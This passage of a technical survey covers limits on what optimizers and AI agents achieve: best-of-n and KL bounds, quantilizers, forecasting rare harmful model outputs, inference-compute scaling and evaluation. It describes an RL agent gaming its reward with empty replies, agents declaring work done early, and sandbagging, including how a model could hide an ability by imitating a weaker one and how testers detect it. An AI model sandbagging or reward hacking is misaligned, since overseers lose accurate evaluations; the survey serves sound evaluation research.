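Best-of-n can return a plan from a given set, such as the plans that would cause an accident, only if it draws at least one of them. If the set has total probability p under the reference distribution, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. For example, if one plan in a million causes an accident, best-of-1,000 returns such a plan at most 0.1% of the time, even if those plans score highest.

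*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, measures the planner's overall departure from the reference distribution. It is the average of ln(π(y)/ref(y)) over the plans the planner picks, where π(y) is the probability that the planner picks plan y and ref(y) is the plan's probability under the reference distribution. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

For best-of-n, KL is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

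Let a plan's rank u be the share of plans that score below it. If there are no ties and each plan has a negligible probability of being drawn, a random plan's rank is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the rank of the best of n random plans has density n·u^(n−1). The average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) under that density is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.91 nats for n = 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2^n, so the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact if the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output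 twice. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ.

### How much a limited planner can gain

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, turns a limit on KL into a limit on the average score. The result requires an assumption about the tails of the score distribution. Let μ be the average score r under the reference distribution. The score is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if, for every number λ,

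E_ref[e^(λ(r − μ))] ≤ e^(λ²σ²/2)

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, so the condition roughly means that very high and very low scores are no more common than in a normal distribution. For any planner π and any λ > 0, a standard inequality in information theory gives

λ(E_π[r] − μ) ≤ KL + ln E_ref[e^(λ(r − μ))] ≤ KL + λ²σ²/2

Dividing by λ and setting λ = √(2·KL)/σ, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives

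E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ√(2·KL)

For best-of-1,000, the average gain is therefore at most 3.44σ. If the scores are normally distributed, it is 3.24σ, so the limit is quite tight. A million draws raise the limit only to 5.06σ.

No planner with the same KL can exceed this limit, whatever its algorithm or training. Some planners reach it exactly. If scores are normally distributed, for example, a planner that shifts the whole distribution up by 3.44σ reaches the limit with a KL of 5.91 nats, the same as the formula gives for best-of-1,000.

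The assumption about the tails is the weak point. If scores follow an exponential distribution, very high values are much more common, and the best of 1,000 plans scores 6.5σ above the mean on average, where σ is now the standard deviation. Mroueh gives a weaker limit for such cases, σ√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c describes how heavy the tail is. For the exponential distribution, c = σ and the limit is 9.35σ.

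Sampling can't establish that the tails are light, because the relevant plans are too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose one plan in a million scores 1,000,000 and all others score 0. A sample of 10,000 would contain only zeros 99% of the time, which would lead us to estimate that σ is zero and selection gains nothing. Yet the best of 1,000 sampled plans would score about 1,000 on average. A known range of scores does establish light tails, since any score within an interval of width w is sub-Gaussian with σ = w/2, but the top of that interval is already an upper bound on the optimum.

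The inequality works in both directions and for any quantity with light enough tails, so it also limits how far selection can reduce the average of something the score leaves out. For rare events, however, a limit on KL is much weaker than the limit of np. A planner with a KL of 5.91 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million accident to 48%, whereas best-of-1,000 can't raise it above 0.1%. KL is an average, so all of a planner's KL can come from favoring one unlikely kind of plan. Someone worried about rare accidents needs to know how the planner selects plans, as well as its KL.

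### Quantilizers

Some planners deliberately limit their selection because their objective may leave out something important. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a q-quantilizer as picking at random from the top share q of a reference distribution, so q = 0.1 means the best 10% of plans. The reference distribution might be the plans a human would consider, weighted by how likely a human is to choose them.

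A q-quantilizer picks each plan with probability at most 1/q times that plan's probability under a reference distribution. If every plan has some hidden harm of zero or more, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a plan drawn from the reference distribution. This bound holds no matter how wrong the scores are, but it doesn't limit how well other planners could score.

The contractor might set q = 3/17 and choose at random among the top three plans, B+C, A+D+E and A+D, which are worth 18 on average. Suppose only A+D brings a fine, which is 34 and isn't included in the scores. A plan drawn at random from all 17 has an expected fine of 2. The quantilizer picks A+D a third of the time, so its expected fine is 11.33, exactly 17/3 times as much. If the fine applied to B+C instead, a planner that always chose the highest-scoring plan would pay 34 every time.

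Best-of-n also raises a plan's probability by at most a factor of n, so best-of-1,000 and a 0.001-quantilizer have the same limit on expected cost. Taylor proved that, for any given limit of this kind, a quantilizer gets the highest expected score. When scores are normally distributed, the 0.001-quantilizer's expected score is 3.37σ above the mean, compared with 3.24σ for best-of-1,000.

The guarantee is useful only if reference plans cause little harm on average. If one reference plan in a million is catastrophic, a 0.001-quantilizer could cause a catastrophe one time in a thousand. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a planner quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, and only one particular sequence of ten choices causes harm, the probability of that sequence can grow by a factor of 10^10. Choosing a complete ten-step plan once, from the top 10% of such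 plans, limits the factor to 10.

### When the reference distribution is a learned imitation

All these limits compare the planner with the reference distribution. They show that the planner is safe only if the reference distribution is. For language models, the reference distribution is usually a model trained to imitate human writing. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a planner can stay close to an imitation of trusted people without staying close to the people themselves.

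Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, and the imitation takes it once in 1,000 times because its training data can't quite rule it out. By the usual measures this is an excellent imitation. But best-of-1,000 will draw the action at least once with probability 63%, and choose it whenever it scores highest. The planner's KL from the people is then infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take. Limiting the planner's KL from the imitation would not prevent this, however small the limit.

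Cohen and colleagues also prove a more troubling result about an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis about human behaviour a computer program can express. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight. Suppose a simple event happens for the first time. For each hypothesis H about how people behave, a variant agrees with H until the event, then switches to a plan with a nearly perfect score. Both fit the past data equally well, so if describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the variant keeps at least 2^−Δ of the weight of H.

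A planner can therefore wait for a simple unprecedented event and follow the nearly perfect plan from then on, at a total KL of roughly Δ bits, however long the plan is. More training data helps only by making such events rarer, which it does extremely slowly. If the objective is flawed, a nearly perfect score may be what the designers wanted to prevent. The theorem doesn't give a safe KL limit for any actual system, though, because it depends on shortest program lengths, which no general method can compute.

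Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. Starting from Mixtral's behaviour, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, who was played by Mixtral. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive a separate program rated the reply. The agent's design guaranteed that its total KL from Mixtral stayed within 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

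With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it used almost all of its allowance to move towards the same behaviour and succeeded part of the time. Once the conversation had fallen silent, plain Mixtral also gave more silence a high probability, so continuing it added little KL. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, empty replies were at least as frequent. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the 20-nat agent over plain Mixtral only 11% of the time.

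These experiments did not violate any mathematical limit, since 10 nats is enough to make an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 nearly certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as 1 in 22,000 real conversations have a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from people's than from Mixtral's, though they didn't measure this directly. They trained only seven agents and discarded one that had learned too little. They also did not test whether nearly perfect plans are generally simple enough to exploit.

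Their proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. The rest of the time, it asks a human for help. With high probability, a planner's KL divergence from the trusted people is no greater than its KL divergence from this imitator. But nobody yet knows a practical way to compute such an imitator.

### When a failed search is evidence that no plan exists

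A random sample can rule out better plans if we know that such plans would be common if they existed. Suppose we know that if any successful plan exists, successful plans make up at least 0.1% of the reference distribution. Then if 3,000 random draws include no success, we can be 95% confident that no successful plan exists. We have no such knowledge for the contractor, since B+C is the only plan worth more than 18.

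In robot motion planning, geometry can provide the missing knowledge. A common type of planner, the *probabilistic roadmap*, draws random positions of the robot that don't touch any obstacle. It joins two positions if they are close enough and the straight line between them is free of obstacles, then searches for a route from start to goal. A robot arm's position includes all its joint angles, so the space of positions can have six or more dimensions. A path has *clearance* c if the robot can deviate from it by up to c in any direction, at any point, without hitting anything.

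*Towards Practical Finite Sample Bounds for Motion Planning in TAMP* (Shaw, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many samples are enough to find any path that stays at least 2α from obstacles. Every free position must be within α of a sample. Points can be marked along the path less than α apart, and each then has a sample within α of it. The samples for two neighbouring points are both within 2α of the first point. Everything within that distance of the path is free, so the straight line between the two samples is free too. The samples are less than 3α apart, so a roadmap that joins positions up to 4α apart will connect them.

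Let P be the share of the free space that a ball of radius α takes up, and d the number of dimensions. Random samples cover the free space with probability at least 1 − γ if their number is at least the larger of

(4/P) log2(2/γ) and (8d/P) log2(13/P)

For a path with clearance 0.1 in a free area of 1, this comes to about 22,000 samples. In six dimensions, with a free volume of 1, it is about 16 billion. If a search with that many samples fails, we can conclude with confidence 1 − γ that no path with clearance 0.1 exists. A tighter path may still exist, but the robot may be unable to follow it because its steering error limits how small the clearance can be.

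Shaw and colleagues also derived a tighter numerical version of the bound and compared it with actual searches. In their test, two rooms are joined by a narrow passage, and the planner has to get from one end of the passage to the other. They ran 100 searches for each setting.

| Dimensions | Clearance in the passage | Samples per search | Searches that found a path | Samples the bound requires for that success rate |
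|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0625 | 1,000 | 95% | 75,300 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1,000 | 95% | 2.9 million |
| 4 | 0.25 | 100 | 37% | 121 million |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 83% | 221 billion |

In two dimensions, the bound requires about 75 times as many samples as the search needed, and in six dimensions over 200 million times as many. Much of the excess comes from covering the two rooms, which the planner hardly needs to explore. In high dimensions, a planner can therefore rarely take enough samples for a failed search to count as proof. The bound also doesn't apply to the more common roadmaps that join each position to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours. Shaw and colleagues tried to extend the bound to these roadmaps, but the conditions they derived can't all hold at once.

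Other researchers prove directly that no path exists by constructing a closed surface, entirely inside the obstacles, that separates the start from the goal. Every path would have to cross that surface, so the proof needs no assumption about clearance and has no sampling error.

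## Estimating what a larger search budget would achieve

Long searches take a lot of computation, so people often measure a planner at small search budgets and extend the trend to larger ones. This gives an estimate, not a bound. The estimate is usually of what that particular planner would achieve with more computation, although the oldest method described here estimates the optimum.

### Estimating the optimum from repeated runs

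In 1979 Golden and Alt proposed a way to estimate the highest achievable score from independent runs of a search method, such as local search from random starting points. Each run examines many plans and returns the best one it finds. According to extreme-value theory, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Golden and Alt used the Weibull type because it is the only one with a highest possible value, and a problem with finitely many plans has a highest score. They fitted a Weibull distribution to the final scores of the runs and took its highest possible value as the estimate.

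In this model, a run ends more than d below the optimum with probability

e^(−(d/b)^c)

where b describes the spread of the final scores and c the shape of the distribution. For d = b the probability is 1/e, or about 37%, whatever the value of c. All n runs therefore end more than b below the optimum with probability e^(−n). In every other case, the best score found, x, is within b of the optimum, which must then lie between x and x + b. The stated confidence is 99.3% for five runs and 99.995% for ten.

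These levels are so high because the formula treats b as known and the Weibull model as correct. In practice, b is estimated from the same few runs, and the plans that a local search examines are not independent draws.

In the contractor's problem, the interval contains the optimum about 93% of the time rather than the stated 99.3%, so it fails ten times as often as it should. Five local searches from random starts all end at 18, one short of the optimum, about 7% of the time. The scores are then identical, any sensible fit gives b = 0, and the interval shrinks to the single value 18. If at least one run reaches 19, the interval contains the optimum. If only one start in a thousand led to B+C, all five runs would end at 18 more than 99% of the time, and the stated confidence would still be 99.3%.

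The interval is reliable only if the spread of scores among runs that miss the optimum indicates how far they are from it. If all the runs get stuck in the same place, the interval will be narrow but around the wrong value.

### Forecasting the best of a larger sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the more modest question of how high the best score will be in a sample up to a thousand times larger than the one already tested. In its experiments, a query to a language model takes the place of a plan, and the query's score is the probability p that the model's response shows some behaviour the developer wants to prevent. A developer might test 1,000 queries before release and want to know the highest p among the next 90,000.

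Their *Gumbel-tail method* is named after another of the three extreme-value types. It works as follows.

1. Convert each p to ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest values of ψ and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
3. Set S = 1/n and solve for the level that one query in n exceeds: ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a. (The published formula has the wrong sign in front of b.)
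4. Convert back with p_n = e^(−e^(−ψ_n)).

The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a p above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a p above 10^−4. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two thirds of its value. Two more tenfold increases in n would bring it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the forecast p is about 0.2% for the best query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the best in 100,000.

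Jones and colleagues compared this with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the values of ψ and so extrapolates from typical queries rather than extreme ones. Errors in the table are in powers of ten, averaged over many forecasts.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries: average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries: forecast too low | 34% of the time | 72% of the time |
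| Share of queries with p above a threshold, from 1,000 tested: average error | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad response in a large set, from 1,000 tested: average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest p was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Part of the error is unavoidable, since the highest value in a random sample is random. But the forecast was too low a third of the time, so it is not an upper bound. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

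They also used the forecasts to predict whether a cheap model writing many queries or an expensive model writing few would find the worse query for the same amount of money. The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In these tests, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew the further they extrapolated.

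The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. An adversary who learns from earlier failures breaks that assumption. The ten highest values may also not be far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecast needs a value of p for every tested query, and p is often tiny. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when only the model's most predictable response was counted. But after 10,000 random responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

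Sampling 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to reduce the number needed. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average weight across all samples, with harmless responses counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the original model gives a harmful response.

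Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 samples and the altered model once in ten. With 500 samples from the original model, there is a 95% chance of finding no harmful responses. The same number from the altered model would include about 50, each with a typical weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the original model's true rate. In the experiments, this method matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

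The saving depends on how well the altered model imitates the original's harmful responses. If it almost never produces one kind of harmful response that the original produces, most estimates will be too low and a few far too high, as with Knuth's random walks through lopsided trees. Angell and colleagues mix the original model into the altered one to reduce this problem. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful response by several powers of ten, so even a precise estimate for one wording may be far off for another. They therefore also use extreme-value theory to extrapolate from the tested requests to new ones.

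### Trying the same task again

Another way to use a larger budget is to restart the planner. As in best-of-n sampling, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is now the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

For a set of tasks, the share solved at least once depends on how p varies between tasks. The table shows this share for three cases, the first two of which have the same average p.

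| Attempts per task | Half have p = 0.1, half p = 0.001 | All have p = 0.0505 | Half have p = 0.1, half p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 55% | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 100% | 50% |

Someone who knew only the average success rate, 5.05%, would predict that ten attempts solve 40% of the tasks and 1,000 solve all of them. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the true figures are 33% and 82%. Predictions from the average are never too low, because further attempts at an easy task mostly repeat a success, while the formula counts the repeats as new successes. If the average is known, the formula therefore gives an upper bound on what independent repetition can achieve, but the bound soon reaches 100%.

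The last column shows why predictions are difficult. After ten attempts, tasks with p = 0.001 are practically indistinguishable from impossible ones. If a tester tries 100 tasks ten times each, the 50 hard ones get 500 attempts in total, and there is a 61% chance that all 500 fail even if each hard task has p = 0.001. Yet with 1,000 attempts per task, the AI would solve about 82 of the 100 tasks if the hard ones have p = 0.001, and 50 if they are impossible.

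Up to the number of attempts already made, no extrapolation is needed. If a task had c successes in n attempts, the chance that k of those attempts, chosen at random, include a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two successes in ten attempts, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. This formula is right on average. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

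To estimate the share of tasks solved in more than n attempts, one can fit a curve to the shares solved in n or fewer. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, cites *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which found that the negative logarithm of this share often falls as a power of the number of attempts, k, over a 10,000-fold range of k.

Another method is to fit a distribution, often a beta distribution, to the tasks' success probabilities p and use it to calculate the results for larger numbers of attempts k. After k attempts, the tasks still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the share of tasks with p below some small value v is proportional to v^α, the unsolved share falls roughly as k^(−α). With α = 0.5, for example, a hundred times as many attempts cut the unsolved share to a tenth. The forecast depends almost entirely on the tasks that rarely succeed,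 so additional attempts at those tell a tester more than attempts at tasks the planner already solves. If the data contain no successes, no fitted curve can distinguish p = 0.001 from p = 0, so the result is determined by which distribution the tester chooses.

A task also counts as solved here if any attempt works, but the user benefits only if they can recognise the right attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* found that common ways of choosing among the answers stop improving after several hundred attempts when there is no automatic checker.

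### Predicting how much effort a task will need

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) predicts how many steps an AI agent will need to succeed, rather than what it would achieve with a given number of steps. It sets an upper limit for each task in a stream, and the limits are meant to hold for, say, 90% of tasks. The method raises later limits when a task exceeds its limit and lowers them when the agent succeeds within it.

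Running every task to its limit takes too much computation, but if a run stops early, nobody knows whether the limit would have held. Lotan and colleagues therefore choose at random which tasks to continue and give those results more weight. If a task has a one in four chance of being continued and then exceeds its limit, that failure counts as four. The weighted error rate is correct on average, and they prove a guarantee on how often the limits hold, up to a margin they can calculate.

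This guarantee applies to the average over the stream rather than to any particular task. It bounds the effort needed to succeed, but not the score that more effort could reach. If the agent can never do a task, the number of steps is infinite and no finite bound holds.

### Score as a function of spending

An AI agent working on a long task does more than repeat the same attempt. It can test a partial solution, find a mistake and change its approach. Its performance is therefore better described by a curve s(x), the score it reaches after spending x in money, tokens or time. (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count all the text a model reads and writes as tokens, the word fragments that language models process.)

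METR defines several ways to summarise such a curve.

- The *score at fixed expenditure* is s(x) for one chosen x. Most published test results are of this kind.
- The *score at practical plateau* is the score at the point where further spending adds less than some chosen amount. A curve that keeps rising has no such point.
- *Returns to expenditure* measure how fast the score is still rising, for example in points per tenfold increase in spending.
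- The *expenditure horizon* is the largest amount at which the agent does at least as well as a human with the same money.

The curve also depends on how the tester measures it. An agent that expects to work for a week may begin differently from one that expects to work for a day, so the first day of a week-long run may not show what the agent would achieve with a one-day budget.

METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, costing roughly $2,500. It based this on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record.

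Six AI agents then started from a record of 85.56 seconds, and METR spent up to $10,000 on a single run. The agents' own records overstated their progress because timings vary from run to run, another example of the optimizer's curse. When METR timed the solutions again, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Opus 4.8 kept an improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Up to $3,300, money spent on Opus 4.8 bought at least as much speed as money spent on people, but beyond that amount, spending on people bought more.

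The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 is more than METR's maximum for a single run, so METR seems to assume that the agent would have found little more with the additional money. The agents also used money inefficiently, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would have lowered the cost but probably not increased the largest speedup, but it didn't test that. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest relied on brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the quality target was reached.

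### Why a plateau is not an upper bound

McFadyen and colleagues measured curves on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), using budgets well above usual. On the five benchmarks below, they tested six models, let each submit up to 999 answers per run, and scored each run by its best answer.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
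| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because testers already use large budgets there.

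McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as levelled off if, over the last doubling of the budget, the score was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase. For example, a model that scores 30.0% with 5 million tokens and 30.2% with 10 million is gaining 0.2/log10(2), or about 0.7 points per tenfold increase, so it has levelled off. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving faster than the one-point threshold at the largest budget. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget.

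A curve can stay flat for a long time and then rise. The contractor's planner that tries subsets in order of size reaches 13 with the second subset, gains nothing from the next six, then reaches 17 with the ninth and 19 with the eleventh. On Hassoon and Dredze's circuits, a planner similarly went from no successes to ten out of ten when its budget tripled.

This happens with AI agents too. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that no model completed a simulated attack on a computer network with less than 30 million tokens. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. About 8% of AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. An average over many tasks hides such jumps, because each increase in the budget lets models solve a few more tasks. But when the tasks are similar in length, the average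 can also stay flat until the budget is large enough for all of them.

A plateau may also come from the way the test is run. A limit on the number of turns or a poor method of summarising earlier work can stop an agent from benefiting from more tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when the same models did not. On HealthBench, the larger budget hardly helped, but a few more submissions raised performance by about 14 points.

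There is some evidence that plateaus are common. MIRI found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period of model releases it examined. So a plateau can be a reasonable basis for predicting what the same model will do in the same setup. But MIRI also found that models trained with more computation scored higher at every budget. McFadyen and colleagues observed on FrontierMath that the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. One model's plateau is therefore a poor guide to the next model's, and an even poorer guide to the optimum.

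The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is progressing. AISI measures a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. For the best recent models on its cybersecurity tasks, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. With the larger budget, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days, as The Decoder reports, compared with every 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

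AISI also found that the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. This helps in choosing a budget, since a fixed one cuts off the longest tasks first. It also makes spending trends harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that an agent may use more tokens because it is doing a larger task, or because it is spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task, and that only the second makes AI less cost-effective compared with a person. AISI says that predicting results at large budgets from runs with smaller budgets is still an open problem, and it is working on methods for doing so.

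### Two solutions, then five, then seventeen

A set of unsolved mathematical problems shows how quickly a measured score can be surpassed. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so a program can check the answer. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

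Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and various setups. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model had solved only the first two in the official run. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300, so repeating the official run would probably not have found them. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, about eleven times as much as the official run. Epoch AI does not treat the five as a benchmark score, because the number of attempts and the setup varied.

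The average success rate in the official run was 2/68, or 2.9%. From that rate alone, the formula for repeated attempts predicts about eight solved problems after four attempts at each. The model solved only five, even with larger budgets, because it already solved two of the problems every time and further attempts at those added nothing.

Epoch AI attempted most of the other problems two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. These failures are weak evidence about what a much larger effort would achieve. If every attempt had a 1.7% chance of success, 172 failures in a row would still happen one time in twenty, and 100 attempts at each problem would solve 82% of them.

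Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29, 2026, counting solutions from any source. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Two, five and 17 are all correct lower bounds on how many of the problems can be solved, but none would have been a safe upper bound.

Requiring proofs in Lean may also have kept the scores down. An earlier AI proof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to prove a deep previous result from scratch. A model could therefore find a proof but run out of money before submitting it in Lean.

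### When the test does not bring out the model's best

*Elicitation* means the prompting, tools, training and budget that a tester uses to bring out a model's best performance. If elicitation is weak, the score will be lower than the model could achieve. The score is still a valid lower bound, but an extrapolation from it will probably be too low as well, possibly by more at larger budgets. For example, an agent that loses track of its earlier work after an hour will gain almost nothing from a second hour.

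Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, describe failures that have little to do with the ability being tested, such as an agent getting stuck on a test meant to block bots or reaching a website's usage limit. They recommend trying a few long, realistic tasks, reading the full record of what the agent did, and letting a person remove such obstacles. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where some login details were stored. The trial cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had approved it.

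Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of best-case result an upper bound on what agents can do. In optimization terms, it is a lower bound on the best achievable result, because a better setup might achieve more. One success is also weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again.

The evidence for weak elicitation is that a better setup raises the score. Testers can compare several prompts and sets of tools, increase the budget, tell the agent when an answer is wrong, and read the records of failed runs to see whether it ran out of tokens or gave up. METR found that agents often declared their work complete before they had tried very hard, so its software urged them to continue. If none of these changes helps, weak elicitation becomes a less likely explanation, though a change nobody has tried might still work. (Scores that an agent obtains by cheating distort an estimate in the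 other direction.)

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Someone could train it to do so, or it might have learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Sandbagging affects an estimate differently from weak elicitation because the model can keep its score down at every budget. The curve then levels off as if the model had reached its limit, and repeated attempts keep failing. A forecast based on those attempts could put the chance of success near zero for a task the model can do almost every time.

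Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, analyses what a tester who sees only a model's behaviour can conclude. Suppose a weaker model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a stronger one gives the same 100 answers. Both models get the same result under any grading method, and adding questions does not help if the stronger model can copy the weaker one's answers to those too. A weaker model cannot always copy a stronger one, because if it cannot tell two inputs apart, it has to treat them alike, and a tester who can tell them apart and tries both will notice. Behaviour can therefore show that a model is able to make a distinction, but not that it is unable to.

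The theorem assumes a perfect imitation. It shows that some way of answering would hide the ability completely, but it doesn't show that any actual model can work out those answers and give them consistently. An imperfect imitation leaves differences that a sufficiently discerning tester can find. Mahran points out that several testers who notice different things can together be more discerning than any one of them. A tester who notices only what the others already do adds nothing.

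Other evidence comes from changing the model itself. Adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, should normally lower its score. If the score rises instead, the noise may have disrupted something that was suppressing it. Mahran cites published experiments in which noise exposed sandbagging, and others in which stronger elicitation recovered hidden abilities. He predicts that noise will raise scores less on tasks that need more layers of processing, so the absence of a rise is weaker evidence against sandbagging on those tasks.

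Testers can also compare a model's written reasoning with evidence the model cannot influence. Tools that read its internal activations may help, but they have the same limitation as other tests, since a tool's failure to distinguish two internal states doesn't show that the model fails to distinguish them. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating. A forecast for a larger search budget also depends on that assumption, because it is only valid if the model behaves the same way after the test as during it.

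## Bounding a planner that faces an opponent

When someone else is also acting, a plan's score depends on what they do. Suppose the contractor announces a plan, and a rival may then take any one of the five jobs. The contractor keeps whatever is left of the plan but can't choose again. Announcing B+C earns 19 if the rival always takes job A, but only 9 if the rival takes the most valuable job in the plan.

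### Minimax value, best response and exploitability

The *minimax value* is the highest average score that a planner can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. For the contractor it is 9, because B+C always leaves at least 9, while under any other plan the rival can take the most valuable job and leave at most 5. In a *zero-sum game*, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect opponent can keep the planner's average score from exceeding the minimax value.

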